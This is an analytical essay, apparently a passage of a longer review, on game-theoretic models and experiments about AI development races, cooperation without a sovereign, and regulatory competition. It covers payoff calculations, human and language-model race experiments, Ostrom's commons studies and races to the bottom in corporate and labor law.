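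When the prize is large and close, almost everything depends on speed and the risk of disaster. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and count what each of two safe developers earns as 1. Two unsafe developers earn 1.5 each, multiplied by the chance that they escape disaster. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so it earns 3 multiplied by that chance, and the safe one gets almost nothing. The formulas then give these results:

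| Risk of disaster | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Type of game | Behavior that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | No dilemma | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | Assurance game | Unsafe |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.3 | Assurance game | Safe |

At this speed, developers do better if they all act safely once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 per cent, but safe behavior spreads by itself only above 78 per cent. A rule that enforces safety helps when the risk is between those two figures. Above 78 per cent it changes nothing, and below 33 per cent it makes developers worse off, because they lose more from going slowly than they would from the occasional disaster.

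Han and colleagues treat everything between 33 and 78 per cent as one "dilemma zone", but it contains two different games. Up to about 67 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer gains by being careless when its rival is careful. Above that it is an assurance game, in which careless behavior spreads only because a careful developer does so badly against a careless one. To be careful, developers in this upper range would need only enough confidence that their rivals would be careful too.

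If the prize is far off, what developers earn in each round matters more, and the problem can reverse. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs for each round. With a benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1, a 50 per cent chance that an unsafe developer is found out and a 20 per cent risk of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each. Safety still spreads, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is found out. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such a case.

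That conclusion depends on the model's definition of social welfare as the average payoff of the developers. Han and colleagues checked that their results hold when a disaster hits all the racers and not only the one who caused it, but they do not count losses to people outside the race. A 30 per cent risk of disaster falls in what they call the "innovation zone", yet few governments would call a safety rule harmful at that level of risk if the disaster would kill bystanders. The finding is more useful as a warning to whoever would run a global authority, because the right rule depends on how much speed developers gain by skipping safety precautions and how likely disaster is, and nobody has good figures for either.

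Cimpeanu and colleagues modeled the same race on networks in which some developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behavior was much rarer than in a population where every developer competes with every other, and they suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential developers. A grid on which every developer has the same number of neighbors made almost no difference. These findings probably apply better to an industry of many firms than to a contest between two great powers, which has almost no network structure.

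### Rivals who watch each other

Companies and governments can see some of what their rivals do and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that do this continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms can develop AI. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because it lasts until safety research catches up.

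The alternative to racing in this model is pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader goes as far beyond safety research as it finds worthwhile and then pauses. Firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance at the speed of that research.

A calculation from their formulas shows why low risk leads to racing. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 5 per cent a year when they race together, and safety research moves at 60 per cent of top speed. If the firms pace themselves, profits grow by 3 per cent a year. Pacing lowers growth by 2 percentage points, so they prefer it only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than about 2 per cent a year. Below that, they would race even if they could sign a binding contract not to, so in the strict sense there is no race to the bottom between them. The public may still object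 to the race, because a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade and the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they took social losses into account.

Even when both firms prefer pacing, it lasts only if each expects to lose by breaking away. This is more likely when the danger is greater, safety research is faster or the firms are more patient. But even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk.

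A firm that can hide its best systems for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes abandoning restraint more attractive. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and the outcome depends on what the firms know about each other. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the point at which the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If each firm strongly suspects that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium has both firms racing until disaster.

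In *Racing to Ruin*, better monitoring doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, which removes an equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection is faster still. A treaty with mediocre inspections might therefore do worse than its designers expect, though for a different reason than in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

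Neither model includes an authority over the firms. When the risk is high, the firms restrain themselves if they can observe each other well enough, and an inspectorate could make that possible.

### The prize and the shared danger

Racers may go too fast because they want to beat each other and because part of the harm they risk causing would fall on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason matters. The model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one company destroys what all three stand to gain.

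In the baseline case, racing companies put 50 per cent of their computing power into this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06 per cent, take 69 months and face a chance of about 6 per cent.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before companies would accept it. Companies acting together would accept a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which is their monthly discount rate. A company acting alone, with no prize for speed, would require 0.75 per cent because it counts only a third of the danger its own work adds. With the prize, it would require about 8.3 per cent.

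Removing the contest for the prize, while companies still ignore their share of the danger, lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each company first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent with the contest still running, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average across the two orders is 65 per cent. If Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the three shares become 69, 20 and 44 per cent.

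The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as willing to run risks for the prize. Quoting the 91 per cent on its own would wrongly suggest that the drive to beat rivals is the only problem.

Gan takes the figures of 75 per cent and 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not findings either. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose to put half their computing power into research. The calculation therefore shows what would have to be true for companies to race that fast, not whether they do. Companies in the model also can't reduce safety work to go faster, because Gan fixes it at 5 per cent of computing power and lets them choose only their speed.

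In one of Gan's experiments, a single company slows to the pace of the common rule. Its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring. In another, all three companies have to spend 25 per cent on safety but may go as fast as they like. They speed up, and the risk falls to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. In this model, a promise about safety checks alone, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, therefore leaves most of the race in place.

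More competitors raise the chance of catastrophe here too. It is 53 per cent when two companies race and 81 per cent when four do. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) also found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. But they assume a fixed pool of resources, while Gan gives each new company its own computing power. Gan's assumption seems more natural for countries, since a third country entering the race would bring its own chips and engineers.

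Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each is fully exposed to the danger its own research adds, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and their publications would also reach foreign rivals, which the model ignores. All the companies in Gan's model are in one country, so it supports the Hobbesian argument only if the companies are replaced with countries.

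### Whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone

The assurance game assumes that a shared disaster makes restraint attractive. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost and, if the system is safe, takes nearly all of its value. If the system is unsafe, both states are ruined. Each state compares leading with following, and because ruin is equally bad for leader and follower, its size does not affect the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

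Suppose deployment costs 10, ruin costs each state 200 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Leading is better than following if the system is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it is worth the expected damage only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". At a value of 30, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 40, so each state would rather lead. Raising the cost of ruin to 2,000 moves the top of the region to 512.5 but leaves the bottom at 12.5.

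A state has a further reason to hurry if it thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts the chance of safety at 80 per cent for its own system and 75 per cent for the rival's, then in this example it would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from going first. In this variant, a larger potential catastrophe speeds up the race.

The cancellation effect requires somebody to deploy. If both states can wait, the size of the catastrophe makes a great difference. In the example, neither state loses anything if both wait, which is much better than losing 26, so this is an assurance game. If simultaneous deployment gives each state an even chance of being the leader, waiting is the better choice for any state that thinks the other is more than 21 per cent likely to wait. With ruin set at 2,000, a 2 per cent chance is enough.

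Tan answers that the race has already begun, so a state should assume its rival will accelerate. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who examine the choice before a race starts and find that a large enough danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Tan's case therefore depends on a judgment about what governments can expect of one another, which canceling terms in an equation can't settle.

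Some of Tan's remedies do not need a sovereign. One is to share the prize, and in the numerical example, guaranteeing the follower 44 per cent of the system's value would remove the reason to deploy too early. Another is to require a deposit of twice the cost of ruin, forfeited by whoever deploys without a safety certificate. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the ruin were global, though smaller deposits would still help. He expects verification to calm the race while both states are far from success, but thinks it could set off a sprint near the end, when the trailing state sees that it is about to lose.

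In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from much the same picture but reach the opposite conclusion. Advocates of a US race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from them.

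A rival that expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage has good reason to attack American data centers before that happens. The rival might not attack if it hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States could try to keep the project secret, though that would be very hard with a project so large. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

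To defeat every army before other countries could catch up, an AI system would have to be extremely powerful and improve extremely fast, and its makers would be most likely to lose control of it under those conditions. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end democracy in the United States even though the race was meant to protect democracy from China.

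Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the assurance game. Their table matches their text only if the payoffs are read as 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine.

This is a strong reply to those who want to race for a decisive advantage, because it relies only on premises they already accept. It shows less about how actual governments will act, since that depends on what they believe. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous. The United States will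 then build its own, because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of disaster to a 20 per cent chance. To change its mind, verification would have to bring the 20 per cent below 10. A government that was 99 per cent confident of keeping control would demand that the chance of Chinese cheating be below 1 per cent, which few inspection systems could guarantee.

The argument also applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually and its benefits spread, a state that falls a little behind can recover, and the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are much smaller. Companies and governments could still cut corners in that kind of competition, which the prisoner's dilemma may describe better.

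### Cooperation without a ruler

Even if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't follow that countries need a sovereign, because they interact repeatedly. Each state could develop AI safely until the other cheats, and unsafely from then on, and the threat of this response could deter cheating.

Let *w* be the weight that a state puts on the next round relative to the present one. It is lower if the state is impatient or thinks the game may soon end. With the payoffs given earlier, keeping the agreement gives 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Cheating gives 4 once and 2 from then on, which is worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). The agreement is worth keeping if *w* is at least 1/2. A state that cares about the next round at least half as much as this one will therefore cooperate without a higher authority to enforce the agreement, because the other state can respond to cheating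 by ending its own cooperation.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when cheating can be hidden. If a state can cheat for four rounds before the other notices, it receives 4 in each of those rounds before the punishment begins. Cooperation then requires 2*w*⁴ to be at least 1, so *w* must be at least about 0.84. If cheating stays hidden for twelve rounds, *w* must be at least about 0.94. A state that sees a one-in-five chance of the game ending in each round has a *w* of at most 0.8, so it would keep an agreement if the other side could notice cheating at once but break it if cheating would stay hidden for four rounds. Inspectors could therefore sustain cooperation by detecting cheating sooner, even if they had no power to punish it.

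Permanent punishment is also a dangerous rule, because one false alarm would start a race that never ended. States could instead punish for two rounds and then return to cooperation, which requires a *w* of about 0.62 if they notice cheating immediately. Neither rule guarantees cooperation, because two states that expect each other to race will go on racing, whatever *w* is. They need some way to come to expect cooperation from each other instead.

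A decisive final prize does much more damage. Punishment works only if the cheated state can still hurt the cheater in the next round. If *w* is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30, and cheating followed by punishment is worth 22. But if a round of cheating also brings some chance of an irreversible lead, worth 10 in every later round, cheating becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 11 per cent. Greater patience can raise that threshold only to one in eight, because a more patient state also cares more about a permanent prize.

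Han and colleagues found something similar when they added developers who start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. When the final prize outweighed everything else, adding them did not change the level of risk above which safe behavior spread. When the prize was remote and developers earned most of their money along the way, copying could do better than unconditional safety, provided unsafe developers were hard to detect by other means.

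The Hobbesian argument therefore requires, besides a prisoner's dilemma, cheating that stays hidden for a long time, governments that care little about the future, or a prize that puts the winner beyond punishment. A decisive prize is the most serious of these for AI, but it is also a problem for a sovereign, because a state that had already won it could ignore a global authority as easily as it ignored its rivals. The authority would have to find and shut down any secret project before it succeeded.

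States might try to enforce an agreement on each other by threat, without a ruler above them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026) in which the United States and China keep to an agreement because each threatens to sabotage or destroy the other's data centers. But each government would have to judge for itself when the other had broken the agreement, and a mistaken attack could start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

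## Experiments on racing and on cooperation without a ruler

Formal models of AI races assume that racers calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well. Experimenters can test this assumption by paying people to play the same kind of game. They can also let people make promises that no outsider will enforce, to test Hobbes's claim that agreements fail without a ruler.

### Two companies and one prize

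*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, turns a race model that Han helped build into a game for paid volunteers. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more, earning 2.4 units a round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared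 the prize.

Developing unsafely could make the winner lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had acted unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had acted unsafely in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser ran no such risk and kept the money from each round.

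For players who make the same choice in every round, the formulas that Domingos and Han give lead to these average earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 per cent, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the rival, which resembles an assurance game. But players can change course during the game, which makes a player who is always safe easy to exploit. A rival can beat that player with one unsafe round out of nine. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a single unsafe round carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and this strategy earns about 99 units on average.

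Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. But after the first round, people acted unsafely 56 per cent of the time at both levels, compared with 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent. The rise from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference, even though it cuts the expected earnings of two players who are always unsafe by three quarters.

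Even the gap between 10 per cent and the higher levels is uncertain. It is fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of its participants, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The differences from the 10 per cent version are not statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age and sex.

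Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely either.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do. If the rival had just acted unsafely, the odds that the player would act unsafely next were about 2.4 times as high. For a player who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of acting unsafely, the chance rises to about 70 per cent.

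This figure probably overstates how much players reacted to each other. Some pairs are more reckless than others, and in a reckless pair one player's unsafe moves will often follow the other's even if neither is reacting. The regression that Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for these differences. Its estimate of the effect of a rival's unsafe move on a player who has just acted safely is less than half that in their main analysis, and is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

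The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is even weaker. After a round in which both players had acted safely, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. Among players who had just acted unsafely, the estimates instead suggest that those ahead were somewhat more likely to do so again. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

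If people do respond to a rival's last move, recklessness can spread from one company to another, as in the race-to-the-bottom argument, but so can safety. People whose rival had just acted safely were more likely to switch to safe development themselves, and cooperation without a ruler depends on this kind of reciprocity.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require some participants to develop the technology alone, or with no prize for coming first. A player who fell behind was also safe from the danger, whereas an AI disaster could harm the loser of a race as much as the winner. The participants were individuals with a few pounds at stake and two minutes to make each choice. A government has advisers and months to decide, and it is responsible for other people's lives. That might make it more careful,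 or more afraid of falling behind.

### Language models in the same race

Experimenters can't easily recruit heads of government, so one alternative is to have language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play them. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) put seven language models into the race that Domingos and Han designed, with each model playing against itself.

The rate of unsafe choices varied far more between models than it did between risk levels among people. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so 22 and 33 per cent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models did so between 73 and 83 per cent of the time. People acted unsafely 56 per cent of the time, and the closest model was GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent.

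That resemblance is misleading. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race, and then measured how much it relied on each fact. For people, the rival's last move had 48 per cent of the weight, but for GPT-5.4-nano it had 7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in this respect, at 51 per cent, although it acted unsafely much less often. (Even for people, the program's predictions were only slightly better than chance, which is another reason not to make too much of the reaction to rivals.)

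Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. This is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. Domingos and Han's model, in which players copy whoever earns more, predicts a similar switch, from 99 per cent unsafe at the lowest risk to 2 per cent at the highest. People's behaviour barely changed as the risk rose. Someone who used Claude Opus 5 to predict how leaders would respond to a growing danger might therefore expect far more restraint than people would show.

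The models also played less varied games than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among people, while almost all the races of the two Claude models fell into two. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since the comparison is between 340 different people and 60 records of play from each model. But a simulation that uses one model for every country would leave out reckless or unusually cautious leaders, and in Hobbes's account a few reckless people are enough to make everyone else unsafe.

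Instructions made a large difference too. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as willing to take risks rather than averse to them, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to take risks had almost no connection with their choices in the race. A researcher could get almost any result by choosing the model and describing its character.

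Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano did so between 84 and 87 per cent of the time in all three cases. Gan's model predicts that danger rises steadily as competitors are added. These results don't show that pattern, but they are weak evidence against the model because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies share a fixed benefit in each round, so if all of them act safely, each earns 1 unit a round when there are two and loses 0.2 when there are five.

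In some of these larger races, the rate of unsafe actions varied with a company's position. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. With an executive who liked risk, it did so 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because companies that act unsafely more often also move ahead faster, and so end up in the lead.

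A language model can also make legal moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but unless they are given the same test, it is hard to tell how far their moves reflect an understanding of the race.

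### Covenants with and without a sword

In both versions of the race, players could not talk, make agreements or punish each other. Hobbes thought talking would not help, because covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested that claim with a shared resource in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, which takes its title from his remark.

A fishery is a typical example. Suppose eight people can fish in a lake or work elsewhere, where each unit of effort earns 5. If they put a total of *X* units of effort into the lake, the catch is worth 23*X* − *X*²/4, and each gets a share in proportion to effort. The group does best with 36 units, which earn 324 more than the same effort would elsewhere. But each person bears only part of the loss from crowding the lake. If everyone does what is best for themselves given what the others do, each puts in 8 units, or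 64 in total, and the gain falls to 128, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

Participants in such experiments receive tokens each round and divide them between a private investment and the shared resource. When they cannot talk, they typically put more and more into the shared resource until returns fall, then cut back and start again.

Ostrom and colleagues compared several ways of changing this. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed ("covenants alone"). Others could not talk but could repeatedly penalize one another ("swords alone"). A third arrangement combined a single discussion with repeated chances to impose penalties. No group had a ruler, and where penalties were allowed, the participants imposed them on one another.

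Both talk and penalties have had substantial effects in experiments, and researchers have found the same in other games in which private and common interests conflict. Standard economic theory predicts that neither will help, because a selfish person would not keep a promise that nobody enforces or pay to punish someone else. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that self-governance is possible. They also pointed to many real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users make credible commitments without relying on an outside authority. In an earlier version of the paper, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991) add that such users watch one another and punish those who break their commitments.

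Talking may matter more than punishment. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a news report on a later experiment that Ostrom helped run, describes participants moving figures around a screen to collect tokens from a common supply. According to the headline, communication helped them more than penalties did. This is hard to reconcile with Hobbes, who expected force to work where words would fail.

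Enforcement from outside has had mixed results. Ostmann found in 1998 that participants who paid for an external regulator took only slightly less from the shared resource than groups with no regulation. A year later, Beckenkamp and Ostmann found that moderate penalties reduced overuse but severe ones could increase it, perhaps because people thought them unfair. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis reported in 2000 that a weakly enforced quota worked at first, until participants noticed that breaking it had few consequences.

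An AI authority with few inspectors could have the same problem as that quota. It could raise penalties to make up for weak inspection, but the experiments on fairness suggest this might make members less willing to comply.

Information helped people cooperate. In a later experiment, groups that could see less of what their members were doing found it harder to work out effective rules, even when they could talk. When they could not talk, groups with less information did worse sooner. These experiments are a better guide to how verification would affect a lasting agreement than Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the people in them meet repeatedly. In the model, racers choose only once, and information usually adds to the danger.

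Having only a few great powers makes it hard to create a sovereign over them, but it probably makes it easier for them to cooperate without one. A handful of people can watch one another and agree on what to do, which millions could not.

The biggest difference between AI and a fishery is the prize. Someone who takes too many fish gains only a little, and the others can respond in the next round, whereas they could not respond effectively to a state with a decisive lead. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the general claim that people cannot keep agreements without a ruler, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that states would break an agreement to gain permanent superiority. Experimenters could test the narrower claim by letting people in a race with a large final prize talk, inspect one another and impose penalties. Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency,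 monitoring and commitments to their game.

### A sovereign written into the rules

In every laboratory experiment, the experimenter acts as a kind of ruler who pays what the rules promise, collects the fines that participants impose on one another and keeps anyone from seizing another's earnings. A Hobbesian could fairly object that such experiments never put people in a state of nature. They show that people can cooperate without an authority that forces them to, provided that somebody guarantees the basic rules. States have no such guarantor, so a state that fines another has to find its own way to collect.

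Computer simulations can make the ruler an explicit part of the game. In the undergraduate thesis *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) placed four simple learning programs on a board of 16 squares. Each program claimed squares by moving onto them and earned a point per turn for each square it held. It gained 10 points for invading another's territory and lost 25 if another invaded its own. Learning by trial and error, the programs kept invading one another and scored hardly better than programs that moved at random.

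Long then added what he took to be Hobbes's remedy. Each program now learned from the others' moves as if it had made them itself, and the four regularly voted on whether to "defer" to a sovereign that could shape their rewards. With these changes, the programs learned to cooperate.

Much of that result follows from how Long designed the vote. If three of the four programs vote to defer, the simulation makes all four, including any that voted against, stay where they are and farm until the next vote. Invasion is then impossible, so the sovereign does not have to deter it by threatening punishment. The programs still have to learn to vote for peace, and the combined losses from invasion give them good reason to.

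The simulation therefore leaves out most of the reasons to doubt a global AI authority. The simulated sovereign needs no army, can't overlook a secret project and has no interests of its own, and no member is strong enough to refuse. Long cites the philosopher Michael Moehler, who argues that Hobbes's state of nature is best understood as an assurance game, in which the sovereign only has to convince people that others will keep their agreements. If Moehler is right, Long's sovereign has far more power than the problem requires, because it makes disobedience impossible.

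## Statistical studies of competition over standards in other fields

The race experiments give evidence about corner-cutting but not about whether governments weaken their rules, because no player was a government with companies threatening to leave. For more than a century, governments have competed for companies that can relocate, over company law, workers' rights, pollution and tax. Researchers have enough records from these fields to test whether this competition lowered standards.

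### Delaware and the origin of the phrase

An American company may incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. The state collects fees and taxes in return. New Jersey attracted large companies with a permissive law, and Delaware copied it. According to the overview *Race to the bottom*, New Jersey lost its lead when Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened its law with seven statutes. Delaware took over the incorporation business and has kept it since.

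Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that competition among states for corporate charters lowers standards, and a year later Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the states had run a race "not of diligence but of laxity". In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware in the *Yale Law Journal* of leading a "race for the bottom" by favoring managers over shareholders, and he called for national standards. His argument has the same structure as the one about AI, except that the American states already had a government above them.

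Cary's critics replied that if Delaware's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would notice and pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Managers who needed to raise money would then incorporate somewhere else. On this view, companies choose Delaware because its law works well, and competition between states improves the law. Romano has been the most persistent defender of this view, and returned to it in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014).

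Both sides may have overestimated how much the states compete. Most large companies that don't choose Delaware stay incorporated where they have their headquarters, and few other states try hard to attract incorporations. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that Delaware's main rival is the federal government, which takes over an issue, or threatens to, when it is big enough.

The legal scholar Peter Swire distinguishes a race to laxity from a race to undesirable results, because lax rules are not always bad. Shareholders can protect themselves against a lax company law by paying less for the shares. People who live downwind of a factory can't protect themselves this way, and neither can people harmed by a badly tested AI system they never bought. The most convincing reply to Cary therefore does little to counter the argument about AI.

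### How rule-cutting is supposed to work

Competition leads governments to weaken their rules only if companies can move, officials believe their threats to move, and the government would rather match a rival's weaker rules than lose the investment. Kathryn Harrison, whose work Konisky (2007) discusses in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, says officials consider whether the company could really leave, how much its departure would hurt, and how many voters they would anger by weakening the rule. A company with cheap equipment and no need for local suppliers can move across a border for laxer regulation, but a coal mine has to stay where the coal is.

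In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labor, the environment, company law and finance. They write that for a race to the bottom to occur, companies must move in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

The first condition is a little too strict, because there can be a race even if no company moves. A government that wrongly believes companies will leave may cut its rules anyway, and lobbyists have good reason to encourage that belief.

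### The statistical test

Researchers give each country's standard a score for each year, and then estimate an equation of this form:

standard = *a* + *ρ* × (weighted average of rivals' standards) + other influences + error

The weights reflect how much each rival matters, for example because its economy is large, and they usually add up to 1. The coefficient *ρ* (rho) measures how far a country moves when its rivals' average moves by one point.

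Suppose country A has two rivals, B with a weight of 0.75 and C with a weight of 0.25, and *ρ* is 0.4. B scores 60 and C scores 40, so their weighted average is 55. If B drops to 52, the average falls by 6 points and A lowers its own standard by 2.4. B and C then respond to A, and each round of responses adds a smaller fall. If a recession, for example, would by itself lower every country's standard by 1 point, these responses bring the total fall to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points.

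A positive *ρ* shows that countries depend on one another, but not that they are racing to the bottom. If B goes back up to 60, the equation predicts that A will rise by 2.4 points and end where it began. In a race to the bottom, countries follow cuts more than they follow increases. If A follows B down but not up again, it stays 2.4 points lower although both its rivals are back where they started, and the next such episode lowers it by another 2.4. To test for this asymmetry, researchers estimate the response separately for rivals with weaker and stronger standards, or use only the years in which rivals' standards fell.

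Countries' standards can also move together for reasons other than competition. A worldwide recession, for example, might lower them everywhere. And if countries A and B influence each other, a simple correlation between their standards cannot separate A's effect on B from B's effect on A. Researchers usually address these problems by finding something that changes B's standards without directly affecting A's, such as the ideology of B's government. If B elects a left-wing government, B's labor standards rise, and A's rise afterwards, then the change in B's standards is a plausible cause of the change in A's.

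The test can't detect every kind of race. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, a government cuts its standards whatever its rivals do, so its standards would not respond to theirs and *ρ* would be zero. The test does detect matching, which is how states behave in an assurance game. A study that finds no response is therefore evidence against a race in progress, but the countries in it might all have already settled at a lower level than they would have chosen together.

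### Labor standards

The worry about labor standards is much older than Cary's phrase. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, trace it to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who set out the logic in 1788. In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) ran the first statistical test, using data on 135 countries over 17 years. They found that a country tended to cut its standards when other countries cut theirs. The pattern was strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

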